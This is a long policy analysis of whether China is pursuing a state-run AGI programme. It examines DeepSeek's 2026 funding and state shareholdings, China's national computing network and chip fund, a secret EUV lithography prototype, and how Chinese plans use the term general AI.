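DeepSeek began raising money again in July, at a valuation of about 500 billion yuan. It first sought 50 billion yuan but ended the round in October with 105.5 billion, or about $15.8 billion. State-owned investors supplied 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in the first round, according to investor details from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, as reported in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*.

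The register lists the 31 investors in the new partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, and the percentage each holds. 凤凰网's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) reproduces the list. The table combines those percentages with the reported sums, in billions of yuan.

| Investor | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | none |
| Tencent (internet) | 10 | 10 |
| CATL (batteries) and affiliates | 5 | 10 |
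| Monolith (venture capital) | 3 | 7.5 |
| IDG Capital (venture capital) | 3 | 3.5 |
| NetEase (games) | 3 | 2.5 |
| National AI fund (state) | 1 | perhaps 1 |
| China Mobile (state) | none | 8 |
| CITIC Securities (state) | none | 8 |
| China Life affiliate (state) | none | 5 |
| China Telecom (state) | none | 3 |
| Others | 6 | 47 |
| Total | about 51 | 105.5 |

The state's contribution works out as follows:

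- First round: 2 percent × 51 billion ≈ 1 billion yuan, which is the national AI fund's investment and nothing else.
- Second round: 27 percent × 105.5 billion ≈ 28.5 billion yuan, or about $4.3 billion.
- Both rounds: 29.5 billion ÷ 156.5 billion ≈ 19 percent.

The register supports the 27 percent figure. The four state-owned companies in the table hold 23 percent of the new partnership. Funds linked to CICC, a state-owned investment bank, and to the chipmaker SMIC bring the total to 26.5 percent.

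The national AI fund may account for the gap of roughly 1 billion yuan between what DeepSeek reportedly raised and what the partnership took in. Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought 9.57 percent of the partnership, which puts the partnership's total at about 104.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek's registered capital also grew by slightly more than the partnership's share of it, according to figures in IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权*, so someone seems to have put about 1 billion yuan directly into the company. The fund is the most likely investor because it had invested directly before, and its money would bring the state's share to 27 percent. This is only an inference from the arithmetic.

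State-linked investors' share of DeepSeek is much smaller than their share of the money raised. They hold 26.5 percent of the new partnership, which holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, so their indirect stake is about 4.6 percent. The national AI fund's direct holding brings the visible state stake to about 5 percent. Liang still owns about 67 percent.

The true state stake may be somewhat larger. State-affiliated investors supplied most of the new capital in Chinese private equity in 2025, so some of the money from firms such as Monolith may have come from the state too. DeepSeek reportedly checked who backed each fund in the first round, but it hasn't published the results.

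### What the state gets

The state gets very few votes. New shares have diluted the national AI fund's 0.28 percent to about 0.23 percent. Even if the fund also made the unexplained investment in the second round, it has about 0.4 percent. Liang controls the other votes because he owns 99 percent of the firm that manages both partnerships. China Mobile invested eight times as much as the national AI fund did in June, and reportedly has no vote.

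A tiny stake can still matter if it comes with special rights, such as a veto or a board seat. The ciw.news article says Beijing has "the only outside seat", which may mean a board seat, but its list of the fund's terms includes only a direct investment, voting rights and freedom to sell. The register wouldn't necessarily show a seat or a veto. Such rights could appear in a company's articles of association, and DeepSeek filed new ones on 24 November, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务*.

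世界新聞網's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 估值在中國AI新創企業中最高* reports that investors in the first round also got access to financial information and a preferential right to join later rounds. In the second round, DeepSeek gave investors little information and almost no room to negotiate. Some state investors stayed out because they wouldn't accept the partnership structure, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. It would be odd for a government to accept these terms from a laboratory it ran. No report suggests that any shareholder has a say over research or can see unpublished models.

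The state has more influence over DeepSeek's plan to list its shares in Shanghai, which the company hopes to do in early 2027. Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO* reports that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to advise on the listing, so a state-owned bank is now both its adviser and one of its larger investors. The exchange and the securities regulator must also approve the listing, so the government could delay it or attach conditions even if it owned no shares. DeepSeek would also have to publish a prospectus, which should confirm or correct much of what is now attributed to unnamed sources.

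### Private company or instrument of the state?

The ciw.news article makes a case for seeing DeepSeek as closely tied to the state. The national AI fund is the only outside investor with a vote, and the article concludes that any company doing business with DeepSeek is in effect dealing with Liang and Beijing. The growth in state investment, from 1 billion yuan to about 28.5 billion in four months, supports this view. DeepSeek has also served Beijing's aim of replacing foreign technology. 陳 reports in *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%* that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model in April 2026 but gave none to the American chip companies Nvidia and AMD.

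Each of these facts has a more ordinary explanation. A shareholder with less than half a percent of the vote can't decide anything. Private investors still supplied nearly three-quarters of the second round, and strong demand led DeepSeek to double its target, so it probably could have raised a large sum without the state. Working with Huawei makes commercial sense for a company that can't count on buying American chips, and DeepSeek still uses Nvidia chips for its most complex training. Governments outside China also hold minority stakes in companies, as the US government does in Intel.

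The evidence on ownership and command strongly favours the view that DeepSeek is a private company with minority state shareholders. Liang does depend on Beijing's goodwill, but those who see DeepSeek as a state project put too much weight on the shares. Chinese officials can limit foreign travel by AI staff, hold up a stock market listing or influence who gets scarce chips without owning a stake. Such powers let a government stop or steer a company, but Groves could also tell DuPont what to build and pay for it. Confirmation that the state had appointed a director, or an order to stop publishing models, would be much better evidence of a state project than another purchase of shares.

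### Liang's aim

Liang has the clearest commitment to AGI of any founder of a major Chinese laboratory. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeated this commitment several times to investors at an online meeting in May 2026. According to one source, he told them that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent, and nothing else. The Wall Street Journal's sources also heard him promise to pursue AGI and to keep releasing open models. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek's managers told potential investors they would put groundbreaking research ahead of short-term commercial returns.

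These are second-hand accounts of sales meetings, where founders tend to describe grand ambitions. Liang's actions are better evidence. He named general AI as DeepSeek's field in 2023, when he had no investors to impress, and in 2026 he put in 20 billion yuan of his own money while denying votes to nearly everyone else. A founder who mainly wanted to get rich could have sold shares much earlier.

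He may find it harder to hold to this. Some investors have pressed DeepSeek to charge for more of its products, and it has expanded its teams working on AI agents, which carry out complex tasks for users. Many of the companies that joined the second round want to use DeepSeek's technology in their own businesses. DeepSeek is also still catching up technically. In April it judged its best model to be three to six months behind the leading American ones. In October it claimed, based on its own comparison, that a newer model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had begun releasing the stronger GPT-6 Astra in September.

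Liang also chose the aim of building AGI himself, about three years before the state bought any shares, and no report suggests that the state investors made AGI a condition of their money. DeepSeek's attempt to build AGI therefore doesn't mean that the Chinese government is trying to build it.

DeepSeek partly shows one of the six features, state funding, but its 29.5 billion yuan of state money is only about 5 percent of the yardstick for a single year. Its pursuit of AGI resembles a second feature, the single product, but Liang chose that product, gives the orders and publishes the models.

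## China's public computing network and its chip programme

DeepSeek raised its billions mainly to pay for computing, which is scarce throughout Chinese AI. To relieve the shortage, the Chinese state is joining the country's data centres into a public network and trying to make advanced chips without foreign machines. The chip effort includes a secret project that people familiar with it compare to the Manhattan Project.

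### Data centres in the west

Most of the demand for computing in China comes from the eastern cities, but land and electricity are cheaper inland. In 2022 the government launched a programme called East Data, West Computing, which steers data centres to places such as Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) describes how officials plan these centres together with wind farms, power stations and long-distance transmission lines. Yu uses the official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show to sum up the whole policy.

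The National Integrated Computing Network is meant to combine scattered public and private computing centres into one service. A company in Shanghai could then rent spare capacity in Gansu, whoever owned it. In April 2026 Beijing made computing one of "six networks" of basic infrastructure, alongside water, power, telecoms, underground pipes and logistics. According to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026), the authorities have approved 17 regional nodes, and more than 70 links connect the main computing hubs with other regions. The country's AI computing capacity reached 2,185 exaflops (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second) in June, up 177 percent in a year.

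That total includes unused capacity. Much of the newly built computing capacity stood idle in 2025, even though ByteDance and Baidu, as RAND notes, were complaining that they didn't have enough. The network should help by finding customers for idle machines, and linked half-empty centres can serve many small customers. But they are a poor substitute for one big centre when training the largest models, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly during a training run and work best close together.

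Cities also subsidise companies that rent computing, using compute vouchers that cover part of the bill. Some cities give computing time away. RAND lists vouchers among the policies that reach every layer of the industry, from chips to applications. The company decides what to run, so a voucher can pay for a hospital chatbot or a new language model.

On 23 December 2025 China launched an AI system for scientists on its National Supercomputing Network, which links more than 30 computing centres. Kazinform's *Қытай Ұлттық суперкомпьютер желісіне негізделген автономды жасанды интеллект жүйесін іске қосты* describes an agent that takes a single instruction, allocates computing power, runs simulations and writes up the results without supervision. The system supports about 100 specialised workflows in fields such as materials science and biotechnology. President Trump had announced its American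 counterpart, the Genesis Mission, a month earlier. Work on the Chinese system had probably begun before then, because a month is very little time to build one, though the timing makes the launch look like a reply.

### The spending plans of 2026

Two investment figures for the computing network came out in the summer of 2026, with different accounts of who will pay. In June Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*, citing unnamed sources, described a draft five-year plan for data centres. Most of the money would come from sovereign debt and state funds. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres and connect them by 2028. In July the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main planning body, officially forecast 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment in computing networks from 2026 to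 2030, mainly from enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).

The smaller figure leaves out private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which may explain most of the gap. The disagreement over who pays may also be partly one of wording, since China Mobile is an enterprise as well as an arm of the state. The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia* gives the draft plan as about 2 trillion yuan. Against the yardstick of 561 billion yuan a year:

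- Draft state plan: 2 trillion ÷ 5 = 400 billion yuan a year, about 71 percent of the yardstick.
- Official forecast: 4 trillion ÷ 5 = 800 billion yuan a year, about 143 percent, but with most of the money from companies.

The state's own spending could therefore approach the Manhattan Project's share of GDP if Beijing adopts the draft and borrows most of the money itself. Bloomberg's sources warned that the plan was at an early stage and could change. The official forecast is firmer evidence, and it suggests a smaller role for the state budget.

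The planners' other priorities are also evidence against calling the network a crash programme. They present the six networks as a way to raise domestic demand and steady the economy, and they expect 5 trillion yuan to go to underground pipes, more than to computing. By comparison, the leading American companies plan to spend $725 billion on AI in 2026 alone, according to Bloomberg.

### Why chips are the bottleneck

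American export controls limit the sale to China of both advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese laboratories therefore can't buy as many chips as they want, and Chinese factories can't easily fill the gap. RAND judges that the controls on machines have delayed Chinese mass production of AI chips by years. China can build data centres and power stations with its own money and labour, but it can't buy the most important chipmaking machine.

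That machine uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits on silicon with light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines commercially. An EUV machine fires a laser at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius. Mirrors direct the extreme ultraviolet light from the plasma onto a patterned template, called a mask, and then onto a silicon wafer. The light's very short wavelength allows the machine to print finer lines than older machines can, which puts more computing on each chip. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that the machines cost around $250 million each and that the most advanced models weigh 180 tons. In 2018, the United States began pressing the Netherlands to block sales to China, and ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer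 there.

Chinese chipmakers rely on an older technology, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, put a layer of water above the wafer to sharpen the image. Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?* cites a Washington think tank's estimate that Chinese factories had 343 immersion machines by early 2026, and many models are still legal to sell to China. A factory can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation with these machines by exposing the same layer several times. The Taiwanese company TSMC began making such chips in 2018 and has since moved on to 2 nanometres. The extra exposures are also expensive, and an industry official quoted in The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* says the economics don't work if a factory needs several exposures to match one by EUV.

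The older machines may also become harder to get. The MATCH Act, a bill still before Congress in October 2026, would ban selling immersion machines to five leading Chinese companies or servicing the machines for them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) points out that ASML's installed machines produce every advanced chip China now makes.

### The state chip fund

Beijing's main financial tool for chips is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It has raised money in three phases, with the following sums in Fortune (2024):

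| Phase | Year | Capital, billion yuan | Capital, billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2014 | 138.7 | 19.5 |
| Second | 2019 | 204.1 | 28.7 |
| Third | 2024 | 344.0 | 47.5 |
| Total | | 686.8 | 95.7 |

The fund is much closer to the state than most guidance funds. In the third phase, the finance ministry holds the largest stake, 17 percent, and an arm of the China Development Bank holds 10.5 percent. Five big state banks each contributed about 6 percent, according to Reuters' *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024). In June 2026, the fund became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, according to Cao's *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (2026).

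Spread over the 12 years from 2014, the total comes to about 57 billion yuan a year, a tenth of the yardstick. The money also pays for the whole chip industry, including memory and ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Earlier state efforts to build the industry led to some notable failures and corruption scandals as well as successes. Tom's Hardware reports that the third phase is now shifting towards lithography and chip-design software, where China is weakest.

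### The secret machine in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine early that year. Its main sources, two people with knowledge of the project, called it China's version of the Manhattan Project. Chinese authorities and Huawei didn't respond to Reuters' questions.

The government runs the project as part of a chip strategy under Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission and is a close ally of Xi Jinping. Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state research institutes with thousands of engineers, and its chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. Huawei has its own reasons to want the machine, because it lost access to American suppliers in 2019.

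Former ASML engineers made the prototype possible. In 2019 China began an aggressive search for chip experts abroad, offering signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000) and help with buying a home. Recruiters looked especially for recently retired Chinese-born engineers, who had fewer obligations to their old employer. One veteran received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the laboratory he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and his managers told him to call them by those names. Huawei's chip staff often sleep at work during the week, and the company keeps its teams apart so that they don't know what the others are doing.

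Another team of about 100 recent graduates takes lithography machines apart and puts them back together, while a camera films each desk. Those who succeed with a component get a bonus. The project gets parts from old ASML machines and second-hand markets, sometimes through companies that hide the real buyer. It also uses restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon.

The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor because the team made it many times larger than ASML's to get more power. By the time of the report, it could produce extreme ultraviolet light but hadn't made a working chip. The main difficulty was the optics. Carl Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML's mirrors, takes months to produce them, and Chinese institutes haven't matched their precision. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

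These details come from a few anonymous people, though Reuters found a second source for the false identities and checked the recruitment terms against government documents. The same anonymous people compared the programme to the Manhattan Project. The comparison fits the secrecy and recruitment well, but they were describing a programme to make chips, not AGI.

### Progress since

Eight months after the Reuters investigation, the prototype still hadn't exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware. Two other Chinese groups were developing light sources. One is led by Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist, and its design turns 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into useful light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5 percent. The other, in Harbin, had reached about 100 watts of EUV output, a sixth of what ASML's production machines deliver.

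In October a start-up called Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source that it says produces just over 15 watts and uses 90 percent domestic components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the device was not switched on, so the figures are the company's own. Experts quoted in Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, suggest political reasons for such displays. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may want to persuade Washington that its controls are useless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and attract more money.

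China has made more practical progress with the older technology, DUV lithography. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that the first Chinese immersion machines were being made by Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company with 7 billion yuan of registered capital. The company had absorbed teams from two rival lithography developers, the state-backed SMEE and the Huawei-linked Yuliangsheng. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, compared with about 130 a year from ASML. The machines still need testing and depend on Japanese parts, but they will have buyers because Beijing now requires chip factories to get at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers.

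AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history to estimate when China could make advanced chips with its own EUV machines on a commercial scale. It does this in two ways:

- By industry: the world needed 23 years to get from the first commercial EUV consortium in 1997 to 5-nanometre production in 2020. If China started in 2015, it would get there in 2038, and if it started in earnest in 2021, in 2044.
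- By product: the Shenzhen prototype resembles the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before that production began. Counting from 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

ASML's history alone is weak evidence for a forecast, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which approach worked, it can hire people who have done it before, and the state will pay without waiting for a business case. But ASML could rely on world-class suppliers and on customers such as TSMC that helped perfect its machines. The late 2030s seem a better guess than 2030 for when Chinese EUV machines will start to relieve the shortage of AI chips. A few working chips by 2030 would be compatible with that forecast, since ASML had demonstration machines for over a decade before commercial production.

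### Domestic chips instead of Nvidia's

Beijing is making it harder for companies to buy the foreign chips that Washington allows. Yu describes procurement rules and informal guidance that push state-linked data centres away from Nvidia and guarantee a market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Al Bayan's *الصين تستثمر 295 مليار دولار لتطوير مراكز بيانات الذكاء الاصطناعي* mentions an earlier move to require domestic chips in state-backed data centres. Under the draft plan for the computing network, at least 80 percent of the network's technology would come from local suppliers. In May 2026 nine types of Chinese AI chip passed a government security review, which lets more buyers use them.

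The US government had by then approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip about a generation behind its best, to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. No H200s had arrived by June. Bloomberg took the delay as a sign that the Chinese government was growing confident in domestic alternatives.

Nobody has reliably measured how much relying on Huawei's chips holds back the laboratories, but the reasons are clear. The chips are weaker than Nvidia's and Huawei can't make enough of them, so companies that depend on them have to run fewer and smaller training jobs. Developers also have to adapt their software tools, most of which were written for Nvidia's system. By mid-2025, according to RAND, developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware.

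RAND describes this as a choice between better models soon and protection from sanctions later. Beijing seems to lean towards protection. A government that thought AGI was a year or two away would probably let its laboratories buy every H200 on offer. It might still hold back if it expected a long contest in which Washington could cut off supplies at any time.

### The two efforts against the six features

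| Feature | Computing network | Lithography project |
|---|---|---|
| The state pays | Partly, alongside companies | Apparently, with an unknown share from Huawei |
| Large share of GDP | Possibly, if the draft plan goes ahead | Very unlikely |
| One product | No | Yes, an EUV machine |
| One command | No, many operators under national plans | Partly |
| The state owns the result | Only the state companies' centres | Probably |
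| Secrecy and first call on inputs | Neither | Secrecy, but little sign of first call |

The lithography project has no public budget, but Tom's Hardware reports that it has more than 3,000 researchers, a small fraction of the Manhattan Project's 125,000 people. Even if the Big Fund spent all the money from its third phase on lithography over five years, that would be 69 billion yuan a year, about 12 percent of the yardstick.

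It is harder to judge whether one authority runs the chip programme. Ding oversees the strategy and Huawei coordinates the work, roles that seem similar to those of General Groves and DuPont in the Manhattan Project. Competing teams are working on the light source, but this is consistent with central command, since Groves also funded several methods at once. There is stronger evidence against it from March 2026, when a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other chip companies called China's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for national consolidation. They are unlikely to have asked for this if one authority had already been directing the whole field. The AI Futures Project also can't tell how the Shenzhen prototype relates to Yuliangsheng's work. The merger that produced Aishengna suggests that Beijing is moving towards a single command, at least for the older machines.

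The project also has nothing like Groves's power to put his orders ahead of other buyers'. The Shenzhen team attracts engineers with large bonuses. It gets many of its parts second-hand because the best suppliers are abroad and outside Beijing's control.

A project that works mainly on inputs could still be a Manhattan Project for AI. Most of the original project's money went on producing uranium and plutonium for the bomb, and chips arguably play the same role in AI. But the plutonium from Hanford had one customer and one use, while an EUV machine can make chips for phones, cars, missiles and data centres. Most of the demand for ASML's first EUV machines came from smartphones. If the Shenzhen machine succeeds, somebody still has to build factories around it, make AI chips in volume and decide what to train on them, and no report on the project describes a plan for that last step.

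The machine will probably also come too late for a race that ends in the next few years. It makes more sense as part of a long effort to do without American technology. One of Reuters' sources said, "China wants the United States 100% kicked out of its supply chains." Washington has reason to care about the machine whichever purpose it serves, because success would remove one of the main limits on every Chinese laboratory, including any that wanted to build AGI.

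The lithography project is the closest Chinese match to the Manhattan Project, though its product is a machine tool and not an AI system. It is clearly secret and focused on a single product, probably state-funded and state-owned, and partly under a single command. The computing network is partly state-funded and might come near the required share of GDP, but it has none of the other features in full.

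## Whether Beijing is aiming at artificial general intelligence

Chips and data centres can serve almost any kind of AI, so the computing network and the Shenzhen machine don't show what the Chinese government wants to build. If its leaders had made AGI a national goal, signs of it should appear in their plans and speeches, in the work of state research institutes and in the budget. There is some interest in general AI in all of these, with the most in the institutes and the least in the budget.

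### What the plans ask for

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, discussed the plan in early 2025 in a staged debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic". The Skeptic points out that officials in 2017 mainly wanted facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation. The government spent only about $300 million on its much-publicised AI "megaproject", divided among dozens of small research projects. That total is less than half a percent of what a Manhattan Project would cost China in one year.

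China's top leaders first used the term general AI in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. The Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party, stressed the development of "artificial general intelligence", in the usual translation, and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. The industry ministry then made general AI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. Projects in that round were supposed to set up data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong also announced initiatives, some of which covered brain-inspired AI and models that reason about causes, but the details mostly concerned healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

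AI Plus, the State Council's programme of August 2025, has much more precise goals. The Vedomosti newspaper column *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026) gives its targets as 70 percent penetration of the economy by AI devices, agents and applications by 2027, and 90 percent by 2030. The government wants AI throughout society by 2035, according to Vesti's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026). The programme covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. David Cowhig, who translates Chinese official texts, describes it in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* as an umbrella strategy rather than a single funding programme or technology project.

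Companies could meet much of this with technology they already have. In early December 2026 the industry ministry reported that over 30 percent of large industrial companies were using AI and that manufacturers had shipped more than 100 million AI phones, computers and similar devices in the first half of the year, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*. Phones with built-in assistants presumably count towards the target, and they don't require AGI.

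In March 2026 China adopted its 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. A five-year plan sets priorities for the whole government, and provincial leaders usually have to deliver on them to win promotion, so it carries more weight than the AI plan of 2017. "General artificial intelligence" (通用人工智能, *tongyong rengong zhineng*) takes up less than half a sentence of the new plan's roughly 140 pages, leaving little room for a definition, a deadline or a budget. The plan gives more space to the AI Plus programme. In a passage that the scholar Yang Jianlei (2026) quotes in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an essay in a party journal, it calls for extending the programme to strengthen the economy, society and government, using China's plentiful data and complete range of industries. The plan also makes "embodied" AI, such as robots and self-driving cars, a target industry.

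Published plans are good evidence of what officials expect to be held accountable for. Provincial governors have percentage targets and deadlines for AI adoption but nothing comparable for AGI, so an ambitious governor will probably spend on factory robots and hospital systems. However, published plans can't rule out a secret programme.

### A term with two meanings

*Tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so translators can render the phrase in the Five-Year Plan as "artificial general intelligence" or as the more modest "general-purpose AI", a system that does many different jobs. ChatGPT was already an early example of the latter in 2023. The 2017 plan also used the term, years before most politicians had heard of AGI.

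Party newspapers often explain a new phrase after a big meeting, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic relies on a People's Daily article published a couple of months after the Politburo meeting. The article referred directly to the meeting and contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI. It distinguished them by the range of tasks they could do, not by whether they could outthink people, and placed general-purpose AI at an "early" stage. The Believer answers that everyone was talking about human-level AI in the spring of 2023, so Politburo members must at least have discussed it. That seems likely, but it doesn't show that they ordered anyone to build it.

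An American analyst who always translates the phrase as "AGI" will read even a plan for hospital software as evidence of a race to build it, while one who always chooses "general-purpose AI" will miss the Chinese scientists who do want to build a machine with a humanlike mind. The surrounding text usually helps, but the Five-Year Plan offers little because the phrase appears in only half a sentence.

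Chinese has a separate and clearer term for superintelligence, *chaoji rengong zhineng* ("super AI"). In January 2026 the People's Daily published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to super AI"), a conversation between the newspaper's commentator and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. The commentator opened by distinguishing the enthusiasm for general AI from the way people talk about super AI. A party newspaper that distinguishes the two terms is unlikely to mean superintelligence when it writes about general AI.

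### The case that China isn't racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the race to AGI is between American companies. Most of China's influential policy advisers, they write, regard today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders haven't made AGI a national priority, and it isn't clear that they want it. They want an economy that depends less on cheap exports, and they expect the wide use of AI to bring it about. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-type project. They also point to a law of April 2025 that promised private businesses stronger rights, which suggests that the government is loosening its control of companies.

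Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also ask who benefits from the story of a race. The heads of American AI companies warn that China might reach AGI first, and use the warning to ask for new power stations, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted material. This explains why the story spread, but the companies could still be right. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke have an agenda too, since they want Washington to cooperate with Beijing on AI safety. Their argument depends on the missing investment, and would be just as strong if American companies had never lobbied.

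Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives a fuller account of what Chinese companies are doing instead. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, written in 2026, he describes three other contests:

- Efficiency. Chinese laboratories try to get more out of each chip. In a "mixture of experts" model, only part of the network works on any one piece of text, which saves computation. Quantization stores the model's numbers less precisely, in as few as four bits each, so that it needs less memory. Alibaba can halve a model's memory use this way without losing performance.
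- Adoption. Most leading Chinese models are free to download and adapt, and their makers hope to earn money from related services. Downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have overtaken those of American ones. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on an Alibaba model.
- Physical integration. Chinese companies are putting AI into cars, glasses, delivery drones and phones that can order dinner by themselves, and several plan to make humanoid robots by the thousand.

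Chan finds less talk in China of AGI as a turning point in history, though he names DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu as exceptions. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese political economist Di Dongsheng similarly describes a national strategy of building specialised systems that bring returns now. He contrasts this with speculative American bets on AGI and compares the American boom to the dot-com bubble.

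The three contests are not equally strong evidence against a race to AGI. Efficiency is weak evidence, because a laboratory with too few chips has to be efficient whatever it wants to build, and a more efficient model might well bring AGI closer. Chan himself says that export controls and a shortage of money partly explain the Chinese approach. Robots and adoption are stronger evidence, because Chinese officials chose to support them and could have put the same money and chips into a few enormous training runs.

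The budget is the best part of the case. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced what ChinaTalk's Believer considers a national commitment, 1 trillion yuan of support for AI over five years. Every major economic ministry sent someone to the launch. Against the yardstick of 561 billion yuan a year:

- Bank of China: 1 trillion ÷ 5 = 200 billion yuan a year, about 36 percent of the yardstick.

But much of this is lending, and it also covers robots, drones, new materials and biological manufacturing. State banks tend to avoid risk, so they are unlikely to fund research that may never produce anything.

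ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic won the debate, but said it would change its mind if the government or major investors radically concentrated resources while changing their tone in public. Some of that has since happened. Apart from DeepSeek, no major Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion in early 2025. In 2026 DeepSeek alone raised more than $20 billion. The Skeptic's claim that no investor in China would invest heavily in AGI no longer holds, but four-fifths of the money DeepSeek raised came from private sources, and the government's computing plans spread chips across the country instead of gathering them in one place.

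### State institutes in Wuhan and Beijing

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) present the most detailed evidence on the other side in *Wuhan's AI Development*, a study for Georgetown's CSET. They examined Chinese institutes' websites, local government notices, press reports and a state funding guide. They conclude that China and the United States are in a race to build AGI, and that Chinese state institutes are pursuing it by a route Americans have largely ignored.

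Two groups of researchers have set up in the same high-tech zone in Wuhan. One is from the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In May 2021 the institute, Huawei and the zone announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform", and a research institute with a planned staff of 200 followed that December. The group's main product is Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles several kinds of data. The other group is from Peking University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose director, Zhu Songchun, returned to China in 2020 from the University of California, Los Angeles.

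Zhu thinks AI has to be "embodied" to reach AGI. A language model learns from a fixed store of text, but an embodied system acts in a real or simulated environment and learns from the results. It needs a motive to act, so Zhu's researchers build values into it from the start. Hannas and colleagues say these values also keep what the system learns in line with the Communist Party's priorities.

His group is building a "large-scale social simulator" in Wuhan and presented the first version in October 2024. The simulator combines data on individuals, groups and public services into a virtual society of millions of people. Officials could use it to monitor crowd movements or to test a policy before introducing it. The AI would learn from the people it helps to govern, and Hannas and colleagues believe its developers expect this cycle to lead to AGI.

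A third approach draws on brain research, which China has linked to AI since 2014. Wuhan's zone also contains two neuroscience centres. Wu Zhaohui, vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a former vice minister of science, wants to join biological brains, virtual brains and computers in a single system. As recently as December 2026, the industry ministry promised at a press conference to encourage research on brain-inspired AI and on world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change.

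The translation problem affects part of this study. Hannas and colleagues translate the Wuhan platform's stated goal as "autonomously controllable AGI", but the platform mostly provides computing and AI services to local companies, so "general-purpose AI" would fit at least as well. Some Chinese scientists with state money, however, are trying to build AGI in the full sense. Zhu wants a system that develops as people do, and a Chinese news report on a similar simulator at Tsinghua University describes a "human-like mind" with emotions, needs and motives.

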